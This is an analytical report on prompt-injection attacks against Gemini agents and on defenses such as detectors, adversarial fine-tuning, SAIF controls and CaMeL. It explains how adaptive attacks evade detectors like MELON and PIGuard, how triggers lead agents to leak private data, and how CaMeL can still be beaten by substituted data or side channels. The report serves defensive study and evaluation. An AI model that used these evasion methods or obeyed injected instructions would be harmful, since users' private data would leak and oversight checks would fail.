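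Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's own Model Armor are detectors. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, so the detector would be of little practical use.

MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize the data. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data, and MELON flags it. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how it works. The rate rose to 95% when the attacking model was given the design, because it could then write triggers that did nothing harmful during the summary run.

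The other five defenses did no better. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to resist prompt injections. The attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, up from 2% in its designers' test. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data, the attackers got the model to perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy.

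They argue from the failures of the trained models that training against a fixed collection of attacks does not generalize to new ones. In image classifiers, only training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

These rates are not comparable with those in the white paper. Shi and colleagues needed one trigger to work across 500 conversations, while Nasr and colleagues could write a new trigger for each scenario and counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked. Their attacker also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing a Gmail user would not. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, but breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro in this setting seems to have taken little, with a median of 13 to 46 queries.

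They also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison was uneven, because many people worked on each scenario and the program had one run. Still, a defense that withstands automated attacks may fail against a patient human, so the attack success rates from Google's own programs are better read as a minimum.

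Two of the paper's authors had worked on defenses that it breaks. Sitawarin co-authored StruQ, and Schulhoff published a description of prompt sandwiching. Shi and colleagues cite that description as the source of their Warning defense, but the version they tested repeats the user's request and also specifically forbids revealing private information. The 95% attack success rate against sandwiching therefore doesn't show that Warning would fail as badly.

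Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios a trigger could not change the agent's plan, so the attack was bound to fail. They note that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

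## How was Gemini 2.5 trained to ignore injected instructions, and what did that change?

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on conversations that contained successful triggers, each paired with a response that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. This is called adversarial fine-tuning, and Google also calls it model hardening. It changes the model itself, so it adds nothing to the prompt and needs no second model. Afterward, most triggers written for Gemini 2.0 stopped working. But an attacker who searched for new ones still succeeded about half the time in an email scenario and almost every time in a calendar scenario.

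### Building the training data

Shi and colleagues built the training data in three steps. They first generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools on a user's behalf. Variety matters because a model that saw injected instructions only in requests to summarize email might learn to resist them only in those requests.

Google then collected thousands of successful triggers. Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP supplied the first ones, and the fourth generator, Linear Generation, used these as seeds to produce many more. Finding every trigger by search would have been slow, because a single search can take many thousands of queries. However, the new triggers probably resemble their seeds, so the collection may contain far fewer distinct ideas than triggers.

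Finally, each conversation needed a corrective response, an example of what Gemini should have done. Shi and colleagues generated these with the Warning defense in the prompt, which makes a model much less likely to obey a trigger. Some triggers work despite the warning, and training on a response that leaked a passport number would teach Gemini the behavior Google wanted to remove. The researchers therefore used the user instruction classifier to keep only the responses that made sense for the user's request.

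Both defenses have weaknesses that matter less when filtering training data than in a product. For example, a user gets no answer if the classifier wrongly rejects a response in a product, while Google loses only one example out of thousands if it wrongly rejects a training example.

According to Google DeepMind, the training taught Gemini to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's original request rather than refuse it. If Gemini stopped whenever it met a planted instruction, anyone could keep it from summarizing a user's mail by sending that user an email containing one.

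### Learning from examples and from rewards

Shi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a given response. Using the notation from Google's attack tests, the loss for one example is

*L* = −log *p*( *y*<sub>safe</sub> | combine(*x*<sub>user</sub>, *d*<sub>priv</sub>, *x*<sub>adv</sub>) ),

where *y*<sub>safe</sub> is the corrective response and *p* is the probability that the model gives it after reading the request, the private data and the trigger. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, so the safe response becomes more likely even though the trigger is still in the prompt.

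In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a score rewards the better ones. This complements imitation, because a model that has only copied good answers has had no feedback on the mistakes it tends to make. How well the training holds up depends partly on whether its attacks are updated as the model changes, as they were for the image classifiers that Nasr and colleagues mention. The three steps that Shi and colleagues describe produce a collection of triggers to train on, which is closer to training on fixed attacks. Google can repeat the process for each new version, and the trade publication SecurityWeek describes it as a cycle in which Google trains the model to ignore attacks similar to the automated ones that succeeded.

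### Why the calendar was left out

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini on attacks that involved the email tool and held out the calendar tool for testing. This tested whether Gemini had learned to disregard instructions in retrieved data, which should improve its results on both tools, or only to be wary of sending email to strangers, in which case it would do well on email and badly on the calendar.

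They then reran the three attacks, searching for triggers against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows their attack success rates in percent for TAP, the average over all six combinations of attack and tool, and the results of two further tests discussed below.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on email (tool used in training) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 46.2 | 46% |
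| TAP on calendar (tool held out) | 100 | 94.6 | 5.4 | 5% |
| Mean of the six combinations | – | – | 47.2 | 54% |
| 1,799 prompts with triggers made for Gemini 2.0 | 92 | 18 | 74 | 80% |
| TAP on calendar, with Warning added | 10.8 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 43% |

Results from the TAP attack suggest that much of what Gemini learned was specific to email. In 500 test conversations, the best email trigger succeeded 499 times before the training and 268 times after. The best calendar trigger succeeded 500 times before and 473 times after.

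Some of the gap may exist because the calendar scenario was easier to attack than the email one. TAP succeeded almost every time on both tools with Gemini 2.0, so those rates can't show whether this is true. If the calendar scenario was much easier, the same gain in resistance would lower the success rate clearly on email and hardly at all on the calendar.

The calendar scenario is also a fairly mild test of generalization, because in both scenarios the attacker wants Gemini to write private information into a single function call. It doesn't test how Gemini 2.5 would respond to a trigger telling it to delete files or make a payment.

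### What the "47% reduction" measures

Shi and colleagues summarize the improvement as a 47% reduction in attack success rate. The figure is the average fall in percentage points over the six combinations:

(1/6) Σ (rate on Gemini 2.0 − rate on Gemini 2.5) = 47.2.

Google's 47% figure slightly understates the reduction as most readers would understand it, which is the share of previously successful attacks that no longer work. That share, calculated by dividing each combination's fall by its starting rate, averages about 54%.

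More importantly, an average hides the differences between attacks. The relative falls in success rate range from 5% to 100%, so one combination of attack and tool stopped working altogether, while TAP on the calendar was almost unaffected. Because an attacker can choose the method, the highest remaining success rate, TAP's 94.6% on the calendar, matters more than the average.

The training also helped less against TAP than against the other attacks. TAP's success rate fell by an average of 25.8 points across its two combinations, so the rates for the four combinations that use Actor-Critic and Beam Search must have fallen by about 58 points on average. Those two attacks need gray-box access and TAP doesn't, so the training helped most against the attacks that fewer people can carry out.

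Even the large falls in attack success may overstate Gemini 2.5's resistance, because the training may have made the score that guides these two attacks less useful. Shi and colleagues suspected the same of some defenses on Gemini 2.0. This could explain the combination that fell to zero, or Gemini 2.5 could really resist that attack.

### Old triggers and new ones

In the test with 1,799 old prompts, the training appears to have removed four-fifths of the problem, but Shi and colleagues present this test as misleading.

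The old triggers probably did so badly for two reasons. They came from the same kinds of search program as the training data, so Gemini 2.5 had been trained on similar text. They also exploited weaknesses specific to Gemini 2.0, so some would probably have failed on any new model, even one Google hadn't trained against injections.

The second reason also affects the comparison in the rest of the table. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of adversarial fine-tuning from that of the other changes. Isolating that effect would require two copies of Gemini 2.5, identical except that one had skipped this training. The other changes could have raised or lowered the rates, so the training might even have achieved more than the table suggests.

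Rerunning the search against Gemini 2.5 corrects the main fault of the old-trigger test, but the search methods were the same ones that had supplied the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and note that their tests cover only narrow, single-turn attacks. A person writing triggers by hand, or a program that works differently, might find weaknesses that these searches miss.

### Adding a warning to the trained model

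Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 with the Warning defense, and the combination worked better than either protection alone. TAP's success rate on the calendar was 94.6% with the training alone, 10.8% with Warning alone on Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% with both.

In this scenario, adding one warning instruction to the prompt lowered TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 by 89 percentage points, while switching to the trained model lowered it by 5. However, the warning forbids exactly the kind of leak that this attack attempts.

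The training seems to have made the warning more effective. If the two protections worked independently, a trigger would get past both about 10.2% of the time (0.946 × 0.108). The measured rate was 6.2%, or 31 conversations out of 500 instead of about 51. The choice of conversations can't explain a difference that large, but TAP may have found a weaker trigger in that run. Another possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 responds more strongly to such a warning because its training examples came from responses written under the same warning.

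SecurityWeek concluded from these results that the training should supplement other defenses, not replace them, and Google uses it that way. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes the training of Gemini 2.5 as one of several layers of defense in Workspace, along with separate detection models and protections in the surrounding software. Google says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, so that attackers have to use methods that require more resources or are easier to detect. The training made some progress toward that aim for email, where a trigger that used to work on nearly everyone now works on about half of its recipients, but very little for the calendar.

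### Did ordinary performance suffer?

Shi and colleagues claim that the training didn't reduce Gemini's performance. Google DeepMind's summary is slightly more careful, saying that the training avoided "significantly impacting" normal tasks. As evidence, the white paper gives a leaderboard score of 1392 for Gemini 2.5.

That score shows that the finished model was good overall, but not whether it would have been better without the training. Gemini 2.5 was a new generation, and its many other improvements could have hidden a small loss in performance. An overall score could also miss a loss limited to requests that involve retrieved data, where this training would be most likely to do harm.

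For example, a user might ask Gemini to do what a colleague's email asks, such as moving a meeting and sharing the agenda. The instructions are in retrieved data, but the user wants Gemini to follow them. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in email might only summarize the message. The same could happen with a shared document that explains how to fill in a form.

Shi and colleagues had used summaries of harmless email to judge the added defenses, and they could have looked for some of these effects in the same way. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with and without adversarial fine-tuning on those summaries, and also on tasks where it should follow instructions it retrieves, would have supported the claim much better than a leaderboard score.

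In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed most of its ordinary tasks with tools, which is somewhat reassuring. But they also had no copy of the model without this training to compare it with, so they would not have noticed a loss of a few points.

### Accounts of the training since Gemini 2.5

Google has published much less about how it trained later models against injections. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) claimed that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance to prompt injections", but they gave no figure and did not describe the training. They also mentioned assessments by outside companies, including Apollo and Dreadnode, but did not say whether any covered injections.

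Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the safety measures and mentions automated red teaming for security, but it gives no attack success rate for injections and doesn't describe any adversarial fine-tuning. Its safety results cover harmful content, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, not prompt injection.

The card also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. It therefore didn't inherit the resistance that Google had trained into Gemini 2.5, and Google would have had to train it against injections again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers to the earlier card for its training data. Like the earlier card, it gives no rate for injections. The one outside figure from this period comes from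 The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported attack success rates as high as 92% for models including Gemini 3 Pro. The rates are from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that differs from Google's tests.

Gavish gave the fullest later account in April 2026, when Google was training Gemini on synthetic data and "fresh attack patterns". If those patterns include attacks that human testers and outside researchers find, training on them partly addresses the objection that Gemini 2.5 was trained only against attacks that a few search programs produced. Gavish also reported that a faster process had increased synthetic data generation by 75%.

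Gavish said the training reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient in routine use, but he gave no figures. He also didn't specify whether the rate fell against known attacks or against new ones optimized for the trained model. For Gemini 2.5, the rate was either 18% or 94.6%, depending on which type of attack was used.

In October 2026 Google published two accounts of safety in its next major model, a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which lists model training first among its mitigations. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported that the model carried out injected instructions in only 0.7% of cases in tests, but it didn't describe the attacks, so the figure can't be compared with the rates for Gemini 2.5. The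 commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model's resistance to injection "world class" after reading the 217-page report. He also complained that many of its scores weren't explained well enough to interpret, and that Google chose which earlier model to compare with so that the new one always came out ahead.

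## What success rates has Google reported for each Gemini version?

Google has published only one set of attack success rates that compares several Gemini versions. It is in *Gemini 2.5*, the June 2025 technical report, and covers versions 1.5 to 2.5. Both 2.5 models did better than their predecessors, but the best attack still succeeded against each of them more than half the time. Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no number. Its results for Gemini 4 come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and don't continue the earlier series.

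### The rates for Gemini 1.5 to 2.5

The rates come from Google's email scenario, with a passport number as the secret. Each rate is the percentage of 500 test conversations in which an attack's best trigger succeeded.

| Model | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 52.0 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
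| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0 | 67.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 4.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2 | 99.4 | 87.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4 | 63.8 | 30.8 | 63.8 |

Google reports the Gemini 1.5 rates only as the change from 1.5 to each newer model, so the two 1.5 rows come from adding those changes back to the newer models' rates. Google compares 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro because it included no Gemini 2.0 Pro. Some of the drop between them may therefore have happened before Google added adversarial fine-tuning.

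The email results in the May 2025 white paper are close enough to compare with these. Shi and colleagues reported a 99.8% success rate for TAP on Gemini 2.0, against 98.4% here. A second run of the search or a slightly different version of the model could produce that difference, which is seven conversations out of 500. For Gemini 2.5 they reported 53.6%, exactly the rate here for 2.5 Flash. Their "Gemini 2.5" was therefore probably Flash, and their other results for it, including TAP's 94.6% on the calendar, probably describe Flash as well.

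*Gemini 2.5* has no equivalent of the calendar results. Its table shows how 2.5 Pro responds to attacks on email, the tool Google used in training, but not how it responds to attacks on a tool left out of training.

### Does a more capable model obey the attacker better?

TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Actor-Critic and Beam Search were less successful on the newer model. Google attributes TAP's rise to 2.0 Flash being more capable. TAP's triggers often set up a scenario such as a role-play, which the model must follow for the attack to work.

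Actor-Critic and TAP both succeeded less often against 2.0 Flash-Lite than against 2.0 Flash. Google again thinks the likely reason is that the smaller model is less capable.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the results for Actor-Critic, which also writes its triggers in ordinary language and tries to make them more persuasive. Its success rate fell from 96.2% on 1.5 Flash to 68.0% on 2.0 Flash, so something other than capability must have changed between those two models.

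Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less resilient than 2.5 Flash because Pro's greater capabilities "still constrain our mitigations". Actor-Critic and Beam Search did succeed more often against Pro, but TAP succeeded in only 154 of the 500 conversations with Pro, compared with 268 with Flash.

Beam Search's success rate was 15 times higher on Pro, and TAP's was lower. If capable models were easier to attack because they can follow complicated triggers, TAP should have gained the most from a move to Pro and Beam Search the least, since Beam Search's triggers are a plain request followed by random tokens.

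Other differences between the two models might explain this. Google trains the smaller 2.5 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, so Flash differs from Pro in more than ability. Beam Search's 4.2% on Flash could also reflect a failed search, if Flash's probabilities gave the program too little information. Without Beam Search, neither model is consistently more resistant. Flash resisted Actor-Critic better by 20.6 points, and Pro resisted TAP better by 22.8.

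### How to test the explanation

A more direct test than comparing finished models would be to paste the triggers that TAP found into the user's own message, where the model should obey them. If Flash-Lite followed them much less often than 2.0 Flash even there, its attack success rate would be low because it is a weaker model. If both models followed them equally well from the user, but Flash-Lite followed them less often from an email, Flash-Lite would be better at telling the two sources apart.

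Google could also report failures in more detail. It counts an attack as failed when Gemini attempts the theft but doesn't complete it, and a weaker model probably fails this way more often. Counting these cases separately from those in which Gemini ignored the trigger would show how much of a model's apparent resistance comes from its inability to carry out the attack.

A third possibility is to vary the ability of a single model. Developers can set a thinking budget for Gemini 2.5, which limits how much it reasons before it answers, and Google reports that performance improves with more reasoning. Running the three attacks at several budgets would hold the training constant. Extra reasoning might also help the model notice an attack, so success rates could rise or fall as the budget increases. A rise would be good evidence for Google's explanation.

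### Gemini 3: a claim without a rate

Google's November 2025 launch post for Gemini 3 Pro claimed "increased resistance" to prompt injection without giving a figure. VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed the claim to the model card when it compared AI developers' disclosures in early 2026, but the card doesn't mention prompt injection.

The card does list jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks, "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". Readers can infer little about injections from this, because an injection need not break any content policy. Google DeepMind also gives the card's content-safety results only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Injection results reported that way would also be hard to interpret, because a ten-point improvement could take an attack success rate from 90% to 80% or from 12% to 2%.

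Google also tests its models under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. For Gemini 3 Pro, that testing covered weapons information, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In a second comparison, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, VentureBeat found that Google's red teaming for the framework did not treat prompt injection as a domain. VentureBeat listed no published injection rate for Gemini 3.x, which by then included Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February.

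VentureBeat's finding is true of the documents Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, but Google changed its practice with Gemini 4.

### Gemini 4: a rate on an outside benchmark

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google called it its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection. This is another comparative claim, and it would be true even if Argon were only slightly better than a weak predecessor.

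About two weeks later, Google released Argon more widely, and Punto Informatico reported the 0.7% rate. The rate comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security work that Google announced in late October, resisted every attack on the same benchmark.

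The gap between the two Gemini 4 models may be very small. If each attack counts once, a rate that rounds to 0.7% requires at least 134 attacks, because one success in a smaller set would round to a higher figure. In a set of about that size, one attack would have succeeded against Argon and none against Carbon. The difference would mean more if the benchmark contained thousands of attacks.

Neither news report specifies whether the attacks adapted to Gemini or how many attempts the attacker had. Both details can greatly change a success rate, as VentureBeat's figures for Anthropic's Claude models show. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

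The 200 attempts against Claude were far from independent, since about eight independent attempts would have reached 78.6%. If Argon's 0.7% is the success rate for one attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts might succeed about 75% of the time if the attempts were independent, or barely more than 0.7% of the time if they were strongly correlated.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers more than this one benchmark. thezvi's review quotes Google's summary that Argon resisted injection attacks "in most test scenarios". That is a much weaker claim than a 99.3% rate would justify, so Argon may have done worse on other tests, or Google may have chosen cautious wording.

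thezvi also relays Google's claim that Argon significantly outperformed Gemini 3.8 Flash on all the tests. This shows that Google was measuring the Gemini 3 line, but a flagship model's natural predecessor is the last Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2025 Google had compared Flash with Flash and Pro with Pro. Comparing Argon with a Flash model makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better protection and how much from the difference between the two types of model.

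### Should Google publish the rates?

The Gemini 3 Pro card gives no injection success rate and no reason for leaving it out. thezvi attributes the vague description of Argon's safeguards to trade secrecy. That could explain not describing how a filter works, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the success rate, which reveals nothing about the filter's design.

Google has some reasons to hold back. A company that reports a high attack success rate can look less secure than a competitor that reports nothing. In spring 2026, Anthropic had the highest published rate of any major developer, largely because it had tested its model harder and reported more. The rate was 31.5% for single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5%.

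Readers are also likely to compare figures that measure different things. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness against known attacks that arrive through connectors, its links to outside services. Anthropic's 31.5% comes from a test in which the attackers adapted to the model, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that OpenAI's model is more robust. Developers might also train their models to do well on whichever benchmark everyone reports.

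Publishing success rates could help attackers choose a target, since a table like Google's shows which model and which kind of attack to try first. The advantage is probably small, because the attacks are cheap enough that attackers can test several models themselves, and the published rates don't include the triggers.

Google's own table from 2025 is the best argument for publishing results. It shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash was more resistant to two attacks but not to TAP, which a general claim of increased resistance would have hidden. OpenAI's scores show the same benefit. Its previous model scored 0.998, and if the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, which customers would have missed if they had seen only the word "robust".

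VentureBeat argues that these disclosures are the only evidence customers have from model developers when choosing a model, and advises customers to treat any use without a published rate as untested. It also warns that a finished product's rate doesn't carry over to a model accessed directly, which may lack the product's safeguards. Google's 2025 rates have the opposite limitation because they are for the model without those safeguards.

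Google could answer most of the comparability objections by repeating its 2025 test on newer models. Since it runs these attacks continuously, it may already have the rates for Gemini 3 and 4. Publishing them alongside the Gray Swan results would show whether TAP's success rate on email, which fell from 98.4% to 53.6%, has kept falling, and whether the calendar results have improved to match those for email.

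## What rules does Google set for agents, beyond training the model?

Google assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, however well it is trained. In published guidance, it advises anyone building an agent to give it only the powers it needs, have it ask a person before it does anything risky, and keep a record of its actions. CaMeL, a research system with authors from Google DeepMind, is stricter and requires the agent to write its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data.

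### The Secure AI Framework

Google introduced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as a conceptual guide to protecting AI systems of every kind. It asked organizations to:

- extend their existing security protections and expertise to AI;
- monitor what goes into and comes out of AI systems, and respond to attacks;
- automate their defenses to keep pace with attackers;
- apply the same controls across all their platforms and tools;
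- test constantly and use the results to improve the defenses;
- assess each AI system's risks as part of the business process around it.

Google mentioned prompt injection alongside other risks, including stolen models and poisoned training data. It suggested adapting defenses, such as cleaning the input, that are used against SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for plain data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, but that the comparison is limited because language models, unlike databases, can't keep commands separate from data.

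Google describes SAIF as a public version of the framework it uses internally. The guidance is voluntary, and Google wrote it for security specialists, AI developers, executives, and people responsible for governance.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced SAIF 2.0, which extends Google's Secure AI Framework to agents. The accompanying guide, Google's *Focus on Agents*, covers two risks. A rogue action is anything unintended that an agent does, whether because it misunderstood the user or because it followed an injected instruction. Sensitive data disclosure is a leak of private information. Google asks that users approve any action that changes their data or is taken on their behalf, that agents get only the permissions their current task needs, and that logs record what agents do.

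Google assigns all three controls to "model consumers", the organizations that build products on a model. Google is the model consumer for Gmail, but a company that builds its own agent on Gemini has to supply the controls itself. Google also lists only model consumers as able to reduce rogue actions, which is odd because Google, as a model developer, tried to reduce them by adversarially fine-tuning Gemini 2.5.

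### Three principles for agents

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) set out the principles behind these controls five months before SAIF 2.0.

Every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The system has to distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads, and it should ask them to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting a lot of data, making a large payment or changing security settings. Since models can't reliably make that distinction, this principle depends on the software around them.

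An agent's powers must also have limits. Security engineers have long given each program only the access its job requires. Díaz and colleagues also want an agent's access to change with each request. For example, an agent should not be able to delete files while it is helping someone write a story. An agent must never be able to raise its own permissions.

Finally, people must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. This requires logging its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and protecting those logs because they contain private data. Díaz and colleagues also want developers to label each tool as either read-only or able to change something. Logs can't prevent a theft, but an investigator can use them to find the email that caused it. Software can use the labels to decide which actions need approval.

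### Fixed rules and model-based checks

To enforce these limits, Díaz and colleagues combine deterministic checks with checks that rely on a model's judgment. The deterministic checks come from a policy engine, software outside the model that intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks for confirmation of one between $100 and $500, however persuasive the trigger is.

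Fixed rules fail when a situation differs from what their writer had in mind. The example policy would allow an injected order for a $90 gift card but block a $600 flight that the user wanted. In a harder case from Díaz and colleagues, an agent sends an email after reading a document, which may be what the user requested or may be data theft. A rule based only on the order of the two actions can't distinguish these possibilities.

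The model-based checks include adversarial training, models that estimate whether a plan will end badly, and guard models, which are usually small models trained to spot attacks. A guard model might notice that an incoming email contains text addressed to an AI assistant, even if no rule covers that wording. But an attacker can keep rewriting the text to try to evade the guard model. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, but 28% succeeded when a program rewrote them, seeing only whether each attempt worked.

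Using both kinds of check limits the damage, because an attacker who fools the guard model can still spend only what the policy allows. But when an agent sends an email after reading a document, the rule still has too little information and the guard model may be wrong. A better rule would need to take into account where the recipient's address came from, which CaMeL tracks.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

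CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name. For example, it can tell the software to display a summary without seeing it.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found a gap in this pattern. A trigger can't give the quarantined model any tools, but it can make that model return a false answer, which the privileged model's plan then uses. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, closes the gap by tracking each piece of data:

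1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of the Python programming language, that contains every step of the task.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out the steps and makes the tool calls itself.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
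4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, describes them as recording the value's sources and its permitted readers. A value derived from other values carries their history with it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the call's inputs and their tags and then allows or denies it.

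The policies are deterministic, like the spending limit, but they can depend on where a value came from. The models still make mistakes, but the tags and policies don't rely on a model noticing an attack.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison explains the design with an example from the paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the privileged model might write:

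```
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If an attacker has edited the notes, a trigger in them could make an ordinary agent start a new task, such as searching the mailbox for password reset tokens. With CaMeL that can't happen, because the program already exists and contains no such step.

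The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. With the dual-LLM pattern alone, the document would go to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address is tagged as coming from the notes, and the document has a list of permitted readers. A policy might allow the email only if the user already trusts the address or the recipient is on that list. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

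Bob's real address comes from the same notes and carries the same tag. So unless Bob is already a trusted contact or a permitted reader, the user is asked the same question whether or not there is an attack, and has to notice whether the address is right. Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start to approve them without reading.

The attacker could also substitute the name of another document. If Bob is allowed to read that document, a policy that checks only recipients will let it through, and he will receive the wrong file. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain for every tool.

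### Results on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

It is less clear how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete with CaMeL. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a 67% completion rate from the original evaluation. For a rough comparison, Nasr and colleagues' undefended agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a different setup. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, which fits those two figures.

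Later tests of CaMeL were less favorable. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%, against 59 for SecureClaw. *SecureClaw* promotes a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so its setup may explain part of the gap. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Without those checks, an attacker can't add steps to the plan but can still corrupt the data, so a high completion rate means little unless the checks were on.

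CaMeL also takes more computation to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defense. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds if the quarantined model handles them one at a time. A smaller quarantined model would need less computation, and Willison points out that it could run on the user's own device, so that the provider of the privileged model never sees the private data.

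### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL protects an agent's actions but doesn't ensure that what the agent tells the user is true. A trigger in a document can still distort the quarantined model's summary of it. Tallam and Miller describe a case in which the summary repeats a planted instruction to forward a file, and the user then forwards the file by hand.

An attacker may also learn a secret from the way a program runs. If a program visits a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Errors and running times can also reveal information. Garby and colleagues found that when a policy blocks an attempt, the software around CaMeL's interpreter can try again, outside the part of the system that tracks data. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

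They also point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking catches every flow of data, and they built a programming language for agents that has such a proof. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when it ran without its policies. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

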